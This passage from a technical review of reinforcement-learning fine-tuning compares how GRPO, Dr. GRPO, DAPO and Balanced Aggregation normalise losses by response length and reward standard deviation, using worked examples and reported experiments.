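$$G\,p(1-p)\,\big[\bar\nabla_{\text{correct}}-\bar\nabla_{\text{wrong}}\big]$$

where $p$ is the share of correct responses in the group and the two terms in brackets are average gradients. Correct and wrong responses therefore have the same total weight at any accuracy.

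At $J = 0.2$, the effective reward of a wrong response rises by 0.0018 if it grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens, and that of a correct response rises by 0.0072 if it shrinks from 1,000 to 100. Wrong responses are four times as common, but each gains only a quarter as much, so the total gains are equal. The totals are also equal at $J = 0.8$, where correct responses are four times as common and each gains a quarter as much. If a model settles on a length before the correctness of its response is determined, and accuracy is the same at every length, the average effective reward is zero for both short and long responses.

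A difference in spread between the lengths of correct and wrong responses can upset this balance. If correct responses are all about the same length while wrong ones range from brief to very long, dividing by length makes little difference among the correct ones and mainly favours longer wrong ones. A baseline that does not match the question's success rate can also upset the balance. Some methods sample one response per question and subtract the mean reward of the whole batch. If the batch mean is 0.5 and a hard question has a success rate of 0.1, its responses have an advantage of −0.4 on average, which becomes −0.004 after division by length at 100 tokens and −0.0004 at 1,000, so longer responses are penalised less. On an easy question with a success rate of 0.9, the average advantage is positive and shorter responses are favoured. The prediction therefore holds with a batch baseline,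 but with GRPO's group baseline it requires the difference in spread. Under the group baseline, a question that every response gets wrong has no effect on length because all its advantages are zero.

An experiment by Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* fits the prediction. They used GRPO on Geometry 3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and sorted the questions by the model's success rate over eight attempts. Training only on questions the model got right at most 25% of the time made responses much longer but hardly improved accuracy. Training only on those it got right at least 75% of the time made responses shorter and improved accuracy.

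Xiao and colleagues attribute these changes to the division by length, but they did not repeat the runs with another divisor, and the changes may have occurred because longer reasoning helps with hard questions. They also found that GRPO did not lengthen the responses of Qwen2.5-VL even though its accuracy rose noticeably, so the division does not lengthen responses in every case.

A more direct test is to train on correct and wrong responses separately. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that the explanation implies GRPO should produce shorter outputs when it trains only on correct responses and longer ones when it trains only on wrong responses. *RL in Name Only* (2025) found a difference in this direction with a simpler form of fine-tuning, where training on both kinds led to longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. That result shows that the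 wrong responses matter, but not that the divisor does. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeated its experiments with Dr. GRPO, but to check its conclusions about performance, which did not change.

Dividing by response length can also discourage long responses when the task needs them. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to detect the objects in crowded images. A response that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that gives up early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, the shorter responses are more likely to have a positive advantage, and the per-response mean gives each of their tokens about ten times the weight. *Falcon Perception-HD* argues that this pushes the model towards reporting fewer objects. If short responses do score better early on, a constant divisor would also favour them at first, but it would not give each token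 of a long successful response less weight.

### The experiments with Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues first compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. They trained it on questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty, then tested it on five sets of maths problems.

With both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while the length of Dr. GRPO's stayed under control. Dr. GRPO's wrong responses on the test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's. The two methods were about equally accurate, so the extra tokens in GRPO's wrong answers evidently did not help much.

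Responses also grew longer early in training under Dr. GRPO, which shows that longer responses can raise the reward even when the divisor does not favour them. Part of the growth that others had seen may therefore reflect better reasoning.

The second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, which is weak at maths. After the model was pretrained further on mathematical text, GRPO raised both its accuracy and its response length. This looked like the pattern in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a developer could mistake an effect of the objective for the emergence of long reasoning.

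They also used the Llama model to show how much the starting point matters. These are average scores on the five test sets before and after training with Dr. GRPO:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With further pretraining on maths text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With question-and-answer text as well | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The differences between the rows are far larger than any effect on accuracy that the paper claims for the divisor.

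The most prominent result in the paper, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is weak evidence for the constant divisor. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so this score means 13 correct answers. The paper compares the model with other teams' models, such as PRIME-Zero, which differ from it in more than the divisor. Across all five test sets, the Dr. GRPO model averaged 51.4% and PRIME-Zero 48.0%, but on the four other than AIME, PRIME-Zero averaged 55.9% and the Dr. GRPO model 53.5%.

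The direct comparisons between GRPO and Dr. GRPO are better evidence, but they support claims about length more strongly than claims about accuracy. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so the comparisons cannot show how much of the difference in length comes from the constant divisor alone.

### PPO programs that already divided by length

PPO's objective, like the policy gradient, sums over a response's tokens without dividing by response length. Researchers had also seen responses grow during PPO training, which seemed to show that GRPO's divisor was not responsible. Liu, Chen and colleagues therefore examined the PPO code of five open-source projects: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. They found that all five divided the loss by response length anyway. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had both reported growing responses, so their results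 do not show what PPO does without the division.

The mismatch predates GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of a fixed length. Averaging over a block divides by a constant, which keeps the numbers at a convenient size without favouring any text. In reinforcement learning, the number of tokens varies between responses, so the same operation divides by a different number for each response length.

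### Why wrong responses may be longer anyway

The average length of wrong responses can grow during training even without a bias, because the set of wrong responses changes as the model improves. Suppose wrong answers average 300 tokens on easy questions and 900 on hard ones. If half the wrong answers come from each kind of question, the overall average is 600. Once the model has learned most of the easy questions, 90% of its remaining wrong answers may come from hard ones. The average would then be 840, a 40% increase, even though wrong answers to each kind of question are no longer than before.

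Liu, Chen and colleagues give this explanation themselves when they compare DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from. These are the average lengths in characters of responses to 500 MATH questions, leaving out those that the length limit cut off:

| Responses | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Correct and wrong responses both grew about eightfold, and wrong responses were about 1.7 times as long as correct ones before and after training. If dividing by length had caused most of the growth, one would expect this ratio to have risen, since the division favours shorter correct responses. The table does not rule out a contribution from the divisor, though. A model often cannot predict whether its answer will be correct, so training that lengthens its wrong responses can also lengthen its correct ones.

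*R²PO* (2026) measured responses to 100 GSM8K questions, a smaller test in which most of the length gap between wrong and correct answers was also present before training. Wrong answers averaged 281 tokens and correct ones 212 before training, compared with 295 and 212 after 100 steps of GRPO. With so few questions and such a short run, the 14-token increase in wrong answers could be chance.

The difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO is harder to explain by question difficulty. Two equally accurate models should have roughly similar proportions of hard questions among their errors, so a difference in the length of those errors probably comes from training. A cleaner test would compare the lengths of their answers only on questions that both get wrong. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also compared several methods on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and found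 that wrong responses were much longer than correct ones under the per-response mean and under another method, DRPO.

### What an unbiased gradient guarantees

Liu, Chen and colleagues call Dr. GRPO unbiased, meaning that its expected update points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, provided that the model being updated also wrote the responses. When a developer makes several updates with the same responses, the expected update follows that direction only approximately, because of clipping and token-level probability ratios.

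An unbiased update can still change response length. It lengthens responses if longer ones are more often correct, and shortens them if many long ones fail because they reach the token limit. The update can also be imprecise, because a few long responses can dominate it.

The value of the loss also doesn't show whether the model is improving. Fontana and colleagues show that before the first update on a new group, the reward part of GRPO's objective is exactly zero under the per-response mean, because the advantages cancel. With a constant divisor, it measures whether the better responses are longer. In the earlier group of four responses it would be −0.1, which reflects the long wrong answer and does not measure how often the model succeeds.

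In July 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues claimed in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* that no rule for weighting responses by length can be both unbiased and length-invariant. In a simple version of the conflict, a rule multiplies the summed gradient of each response by a weight $w(T)$ that depends on the response's length $T$. The weight must be the same for every length if the expected update is to follow the reward gradient whatever the rewards are, but it must be $1/T$ to give every response the same total token weight. Both conditions can hold only if all responses are equally long.

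The claim depends on realizability, meaning which probability distributions the model can produce. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, notes that Ding and colleagues state explicit assumptions about it. Such assumptions are necessary because updates to a model with a single parameter, for example, can only raise or lower that parameter, so a length weighting may change the size of an update without changing its direction.

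### When a length-normalised update still raises the reward

A biased update may still point in a good direction, though not the best one. Schwab asks when dividing by length would lower the expected reward. His analysis covers agents that attempt each request once, with the mean reward of the batch as the baseline. Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent takes.

Dividing by length can lower the expected reward only if lengths vary among the successes or among the failures. The gradients of all possible responses average to zero, so the average gradient of successes points in the opposite direction to that of failures. If all successes had one length and all failures another, dividing by length would only change how strongly each average counts, and a sufficiently small step would still raise the expected reward.

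In Schwab's counterexample, a model chooses among three outcomes. It has one adjustable score, called a logit, for each outcome, and converts the logits into probabilities. The success rate is 0.9.

| Outcome | Steps | Probability | Effective reward | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0.1 | −0.009 | −0.0019 |
| Short success | 1 | 0.1 | +0.100 | +0.0090 |
| Long success | 100 | 0.8 | +0.001 | −0.0071 |

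The last column gives the expected update for a step size of 1. Without dividing by length, the logits would change by −0.09 for the failure, +0.01 for the short success and +0.08 for the long success. With the division, the short success has such a high effective reward that the long success falls below the average of 0.0099, so its logit also goes down, and by more than the failure's. Since the long success had 80% of the probability, its decline makes the failure slightly more likely. The expected reward therefore falls, even though each success has a higher effective reward than the failure.

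At the example's probabilities, the direction reverses only if the long success takes more than about 33 times as many steps as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 other sets of probabilities. None led to a decline at a length ratio of 10 or less, three did at a ratio of 20, and 156 (13%) did at a ratio of 100. These proportions come from a grid of artificial cases, so they don't measure how often the problem arises in real tasks.

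The way the model is updated also matters. A natural-gradient update measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters do. Schwab proves that a small length-normalised natural-gradient step never lowers the expected reward if the model can set the probability of every outcome freely and rewards are always 0 or 1. In the example, this step would reduce the probability of failure. But the guarantee does not extend to language models, whose parameters affect many responses at once. Schwab gives a one-parameter version of the example in which even the natural-gradient update lowers the reward.

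To see what happens over a longer period, Schwab simulated an agent that can finish a task directly in one step or take one of two longer branches of 50 to 150 steps. Finishing directly always earns a reward of 1. At first, the agent finishes directly only 10% of the time and usually takes a longer branch that also tends to succeed. The table gives the expected reward averaged over 32 runs, which starts at 0.855.

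| Update | Change after 512 attempts | Expected reward after 8,192 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No division by length | +0.021 | 0.955 |
| Divided by each attempt's own length | −0.004 | 0.971 |
| Divided by the mean length of all attempts | +0.021 | 0.954 |

Dividing by each attempt's own length lowered the reward at first, but the agent recovered and finished ahead, probably because the shortest path in this simulation was also the best one, so favouring short successes eventually helped. The final ranking was the same when Schwab halved or doubled the step size. Dividing every attempt by the same mean length caused no early decline, which confirms that the decline came from weighting attempts differently by length.

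The simulation weakens the argument that an unbiased update must give a better model. An update's direction describes only the next small step, so a biased rule can do better over a whole run if its bias suits the task. The same bias would be harmful in the detection task of *Falcon Perception-HD*, where the best outputs are long.

A developer could in principle check whether the length-normalised update is currently helping. Schwab gives an unbiased estimate of the immediate change in expected reward, computed from independently sampled attempts. In the three-outcome example, this estimate correctly indicated a decline in 75% of cases with 32 attempts and 95% with 512. A simpler estimate, which reuses the same attempts throughout the calculation, wrongly indicated an improvement on average with fewer than 50 attempts. Neither has been tried on a large language model, where calculating and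 storing a gradient for every response could take a lot of compute and memory.

### Why the size of the constant usually matters little

Dividing by a generation budget of 3,000 tokens makes the gradient 3,000 times smaller than summing alone. With plain gradient descent, the steps would shrink by the same factor unless the developer raised the learning rate. Most GRPO-type training uses AdamW, which largely removes this difference in step size.

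For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of the gradient, $\hat m$, and of its square, $\hat v$. Apart from a separate term that gradually shrinks the parameters, its step is proportional to

$$\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Multiplying all gradients by a factor $\phi$ multiplies $\hat m$ by $\phi$ and $\hat v$ by $\phi^2$, so the step becomes

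$$\frac{\phi\,\hat m}{\phi\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, $\phi$ cancels. Fontana and colleagues prove this for rewards multiplied by a constant. A constant divisor scales the gradient in the same way, here with $\phi = 1/3{,}000$.

The cancellation requires $\varepsilon$ to be much smaller than $\phi\sqrt{\hat v}$. The usual value in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement-learning programs use $10^{-5}$. Suppose $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is $10^{-4}$ for some parameter before the division. The step, as a share of its size with $\varepsilon = 0$, is then:

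| ε | Without division | Divided by 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 99.99% | 77% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.3% |

With the larger $\varepsilon$, the division almost stops updates to this parameter. Fontana and colleagues point out that papers often do not report $\varepsilon$, so readers may not be able to tell whether it affected a given experiment.

A KL penalty can also prevent the cancellation. If the program divides the reward part of the loss by 3,000 but leaves the penalty unchanged, the penalty becomes 3,000 times as strong relative to the reward. Dividing both by the same number avoids this. The problem does not arise in the experiments by Liu, Chen and colleagues, because they used no penalty.

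The constant also has to stay the same throughout training. If a developer doubles the generation budget halfway through and the divisor doubles with it, the new gradients are half as large relative to AdamW's running averages, so the steps are too small until the averages adjust.

AdamW cannot cancel the per-response mean in this way, because the mean scales each response's gradient by a different factor and AdamW receives only the sum of the scaled gradients.

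## The case for averaging over all tokens: DAPO

Dr. GRPO was one of two corrections to GRPO's division by response length that appeared in March 2025. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the other in *DAPO*. They used the token mean, which divides by the total number of tokens in all the responses instead of by each response's own length. They were trying to match DeepSeek's results with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Plain GRPO had reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's version of the same model.

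### The objective and the two reasons for it

For a question with $G$ sampled responses of lengths $T_1$ to $T_G$, DAPO raises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\right]$$

The symbols have the same meaning as in the GRPO objective. DAPO drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability before clipping applies. It also discards groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong, since their advantages are zero, and samples more questions until the batch is full.

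The first reason to use the token mean is that the per-response mean gives less weight to each token in a long response, even when the response is good. Suppose two correct responses, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 10,000, contain the same useful step, such as checking an intermediate result. Under the per-response mean, the step's tokens get a tenth as much weight in the longer response. The token mean gives them equal weight in both, so the model learns as much from the step in either response.

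The second reason is that averaging over all tokens penalises long, bad responses more heavily. Yu and colleagues observed that excessively long responses often contained gibberish or repeated words. If a wrong response starts repeating itself after 1,000 tokens and continues to 10,000, the per-response mean gives it no more total weight than if it had stopped at 1,000, whereas the token mean gives it more weight with every repetition.

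However, weighting all tokens equally has a drawback in long correct responses. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so the token mean reinforces a pointless digression as strongly as the steps that solved the problem.

Yu and colleagues found that response length and entropy both rose more than they considered healthy under the per-response mean, and that the token mean restrained this growth. Fan and colleagues predict that the token mean raises entropy, but it can also lower it. Their argument applies when the penalised token was the model's first choice, as it often is in a repeated phrase. When the token was an unlikely one, as in gibberish, most of the probability it loses goes to tokens that were already likely, so entropy falls.

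### The separate penalty for overlong responses

DAPO also discourages very long responses through the reward, and it is easy to confuse this with the token mean. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. For a response of $T$ tokens, the program then adds

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & T \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - T}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < T \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & T > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

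A correct response of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. The gradual penalty replaces the common practice of counting a response that hits the length limit as wrong. Yu and colleagues also tried leaving these truncated responses out of the loss, which they call Overlong Filtering.

The penalty applies only to responses longer than 16,384 tokens, and it can turn a positive advantage negative by lowering the reward. The token mean affects responses of every length but cannot change the sign of an advantage. A developer can use either alone. Together they reinforce each other, because the penalty makes a negative advantage more likely for the longest responses and the token mean gives those responses the most weight.

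### How much the token mean added

Yu and colleagues added their changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. The *Recipe* (2025) for running DAPO in the open-source program verl lists later runs of three of these configurations.

| Change added | Original runs | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30% | – |
| Overlong Filtering | 36% | – |
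| Higher upper clipping limit | 38% | – |
| Penalty for overlong responses | 41% | 44% |
| Token mean | 42% | 50% |
| Replacing all-correct and all-wrong groups (DAPO) | 50% | 52% |

The token mean added one point in the original runs, the smallest gain of the five. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little for accuracy and recommend it mainly because it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. Adding it after the penalty may have reduced its measured effect, since the penalty was already discouraging the overlong responses that the token mean is supposed to suppress.

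In the later runs, the token mean appears to add six points. But the run without it used a different type of processor and older software, so the gap may have other causes. Scores from the two sets of runs also differ by three points without the token mean and by eight with it, far more than the one-point difference in the original comparison. Some of this discrepancy may come from Overlong Filtering. According to verl, most of the original experiments, including the best one, did not use it, although the original table lists it as the first cumulative step.

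### Tokens of one group or of the whole batch

"All tokens" can mean the tokens in the responses to one question or those in the whole batch. For $P$ questions whose groups contain $N_1$ to $N_P$ tokens, the two versions of the loss are

$$L_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i,t}\ell_{p,i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{batch}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{p} N_p}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{i,t}\ell_{p,i,t}$$

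Suppose that a batch has four responses of 100 tokens to an easy question and four of 900 tokens to a hard one:

| Divisor | Each token, easy question | Each token, hard question | Share of total weight, easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the group | 1/800 | 1/7,200 | 50% and 50% |
| Tokens of the batch | 1/4,000 | 1/4,000 | 10% and 90% |

When all responses to the same question are equally long, a group-wide token mean gives exactly the same weights as GRPO's per-response mean. Switching between them therefore changes little if lengths differ mainly between questions. Only the batch-wide token mean gives a reasoning step the same weight wherever it appears, but it also lets questions with long responses dominate the update.

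The formula in *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in the group. However, Yu and colleagues ran their experiments in verl, where the token-mean setting averages over all tokens in a mini-batch, the part of the batch used for one update. Each of their updates used 512 responses, which made up the groups for 32 questions. Their published results therefore probably come from averaging over the whole mini-batch, not from the printed formula.

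TRL, a training library from Hugging Face, has a similar mismatch. Its *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives the group-wide formula for the "dapo" loss. In May 2026, the TRL collaborator kashif (2026) submitted a draft code change, *Match the Liger dapo/cispo/vespo normalizer to the non-Liger path*. According to its description, TRL's standard code divides this loss by the total tokens of the whole generation batch, while the code that uses Liger, an optional add-on, normalises it differently. The draft would make the Liger code match the standard code, but it was marked not to be merged before a new release of Liger. Until such a change takes effect, switching on Liger can change the training objective.

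Two other libraries document the batch-wide version. Swift's *Loss Types* says the "dapo" loss divides by the number of response tokens across all processes, and Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* says it divides by the number in the full accumulated batch. Unsloth also lists a separate option that divides by the tokens in the local batch only, and warns that its results can vary with the size of that batch. In the example above, using this option with each question as its own local batch would reproduce the group-wide weights.

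The batch-wide version is also closer to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor. Within one update, the two differ only by a factor that is the same for every token, which explains why verl describes its token-mean setting as matching the recommendations of both DAPO and Dr. GRPO. Hugging Face states that DAPO's formula reduces length bias but doesn't eliminate it. Some bias remains because a response's own tokens count toward the divisor. If the other seven responses in a group total 7,000 tokens, lengthening the eighth from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens lowers the weight of each of its tokens by 27%. Under the per-response mean, the reduction would be 75%. With the batch-wide divisor and 511 other responses averaging 1,000 tokens, it would be 0.6%.

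### When wrong responses are longer

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object, like Fan and colleagues, that the token mean makes the balance between correct and wrong responses depend on their lengths. They separate the objective for one group into a positive and a negative part. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, GRPO's advantages are $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each correct response and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each wrong one. Substituting these into the token mean gives

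$$J_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{N}\left(\bar T_{+}\,\bar\delta_{+} - \bar T_{-}\,\bar\delta_{-}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the group, and $\bar T_{+}$ and $\bar T_{-}$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong responses. The $\bar\delta$ terms are the average contributions per token before multiplication by the advantage. The corresponding formula for the per-response mean is

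$$J_{\text{response}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\left(\bar\delta_{+}' - \bar\delta_{-}'\right)$$

where the primes indicate averages taken first within each response and then across responses. The success rate affects both parts equally in either formula. Under the token mean, though, the negative part has three times the weight of the positive one if wrong responses are three times as long. Huang and colleagues call this sign-length coupling.

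As in Fan and colleagues' argument, this imbalance is relative to equal weight per response, not to the policy gradient. In practice, an update made up mostly of negative terms may destabilise training.

Such imbalances seem to be common in agents that use tools. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) compares the overall credit that a batch gives to tool calls under both rules. This credit encourages tool use when it is positive and discourages it when it is negative. Weighting by length turned positive credit negative in 73.6% of batches. The penalty also falls on tool calls that worked but were part of an attempt with a wrong final answer. This result concerns the direction of the updates, which need not make the agent less capable.

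*Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) therefore gives each attempt equal weight, and so does the practical version of the method in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026). *Outcome-Mass Alignment* also adapts Fan and colleagues' covariance formula to the loss, replacing an attempt's advantage with its average loss. If length is unrelated to the average loss, the token mean and the per-response mean of the loss are equal, however much the lengths vary. Their gradients can still differ, because the formula for the gradients uses the average gradient instead of the average loss.

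### Averaging correct and wrong responses separately

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, Balanced Aggregation, takes one token mean over the correct responses and another over the wrong ones. It then combines them according to the number of responses on each side:

$$J_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\,L_{+} + \frac{G-k}{G}\,L_{-}$$

Here $L_{+}$ and $L_{-}$ are the two token means, including the advantages. These proportions give both sides equal total weight. For rewards with more than two values, a generalised version balances the sides by the total size of their advantages instead of the number of responses.

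In the group of four responses used to compare the other divisors, the correct responses have 400 tokens in total and the wrong ones have 1,200. Balanced Aggregation gives each correct token a weight of +0.00125 and each wrong token a weight of −0.00042. As under the token mean, the 300-token correct response has three times the influence of the 100-token one, but the weights of all four responses add up to zero.

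The method also brings back part of the problem Dr. GRPO was meant to solve. If every wrong response doubled in length, the penalty on each of its tokens would fall by half. An opening sentence shared by all four responses would again become more likely, with a net weight of about +1.7 thousandths, close to the +1.8 under the per-response mean.

Huang and colleagues compared the three rules with all other settings equal, so their experiment tests the divisor more directly than DAPO's stepwise comparison does. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response and Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 8,192. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 16 responses per question. The training questions came from DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 maths problems, or Polaris, which has about 53,000. The table shows accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks and one programming benchmark, first at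 its peak during training and then at the final step.

| Model and training data | Per-response mean | Token mean | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

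Balanced Aggregation trailed at least one of the other rules in three of these eight comparisons. It also trailed in three of eight comparisons on a second measure, the best result from eight attempts, where it finished last of the three rules at the final step for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. Its largest lead in the table is 2.1 points, and its other four leads are all below half a point. The results give one figure per setting with no spread across repeated runs, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

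The evidence that Balanced Aggregation is more stable is somewhat better. On average over the four settings, accuracy fell from its peak by 2.0 points with Balanced Aggregation, 2.6 with the per-response mean and 3.7 with the token mean. Peak accuracy was almost the same for all three, between 41.9% and 42.2%, so a developer who saves the model regularly and keeps the best version would gain little from Balanced Aggregation.

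Huang and colleagues also point to the loss curves of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The loss stayed well above zero under the token mean but fluctuated around zero under the other two rules. This confirms that wrong responses were longer, but it is weak evidence of harm because, as Fontana and colleagues note, the value of the loss does not show whether the model is improving.

### When each rule should win

Huang and colleagues propose a condition for choosing between the two older rules. The token mean should do better when response lengths vary widely but correct and wrong responses have similar average lengths, because weighting responses equally would then suppress long responses while correcting little imbalance between correct and wrong ones. The per-response mean should do better when lengths vary little overall but wrong responses are clearly longer.

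The two models differ in the expected way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, and the gap between correct and wrong responses was generally smaller. The token mean beat the per-response mean in six of that model's eight results across both measures. Qwen3-1.7B's responses varied less and the gap was larger, but each rule did better in four results, with the per-response mean ahead mainly at the end of training. Huang and colleagues call this a reversal between the models, which overstates the result for Qwen3-1.7B. Variation and gap also changed together, along with the model and the length limit, so the experiment cannot show that either quantity determines which rule does better.

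Some developers choose the token mean because they want a model to write responses of very different lengths. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response by choosing one of three modes: almost no reasoning, brief reasoning or long reasoning. The first two have limits of 1,024 and 3,000 tokens, and a correct answer in either earns less reward the longer it is. The per-response mean would give tokens in the long mode the least weight, although the model needs that mode for the hardest problems. It would also distort the choice of mode, because the token that selects the mode would have 16 times as much weight in a 256-token response as in a 4,096-token response.

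On 500 held-out MATH questions, training reduced the model's average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. The rewards and token limits also favour short answers, so the shorter responses alone are not evidence for the token mean. The condition proposed by Huang and colleagues does not clearly favour either rule here. The three modes make lengths vary widely, which favours the token mean. But the brief modes were also more accurate than the long one, so wrong responses may well be longer on average, which favours the per-response mean.

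## The dispute over dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO also contains a normalisation that has nothing to do with tokens. After subtracting the group's mean reward $\bar R$, it divides the result by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

All responses to a question share the same $\sigma$, so dividing by it changes how much the question counts relative to other questions, but not how much a long response counts relative to a short one in the same group. Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by response length, so people often confuse the two disputes.

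### Eight responses to one question

Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. If four are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation turns advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 into +1 and −1. If only one is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so +0.875 and −0.125 become +2.65 and −0.38. The last two columns show the sum of the correct responses' advantages divided by eight, which measures how strongly the question affects the update.

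| Correct responses | Unscaled advantages | Scaled advantages | Strength, unscaled | Strength, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875, −0.125 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 of 8 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1, −1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125, −0.875 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the most weight to very easy and very hard questions, because their rewards have the smallest standard deviations. Liu, Chen and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. They add that reinforcement learning usually computes the standard deviation over a whole batch, which scales every question equally.

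"Over-weighted" here means relative to the policy gradient. A group split evenly between correct and incorrect responses has the strongest update with or without the division. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the advantages almost threefold when one response in eight is correct, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. But it also halves the advantages in an evenly split group, and a higher learning rate can make up for a reduction shared by all questions. Relative to the evenly split group, the question with one correct response in eight loses only about a third of its weight.

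### What the scaled update maximises

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a single group exactly. With $k$ correct responses out of $G$, each correct response has a scaled advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Averaging the advantage times the gradient over the group gives

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,\big[\bar\nabla_{\text{correct}}-\bar\nabla_{\text{wrong}}\big] = \sigma\,\big[\bar\nabla_{\text{correct}}-\bar\nabla_{\text{wrong}}\big]$$

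where the two terms in brackets are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong responses. The two sides are equal because the variance of the rewards, $\sigma^2$, is the share of correct responses times the share of wrong ones. Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$. These two factors are the strengths in the table.

In a large group, $\sigma$ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the question. The unscaled update then follows the gradient of $p$ itself, and the scaled one follows

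$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, had already derived this limit. The arcsine objective and the plain success rate are both highest when the model solves every question, but they weight improvements differently. Raising a success rate from 0% to 5% adds 0.45 to the arcsine objective, while raising it from 45% to 50% adds only 0.10. Under the plain success rate, each improvement adds 0.05.

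Both results use the gradient of a response's full log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If an implementation also divides by each response's length, as GRPO originally did, neither objective describes the update exactly.

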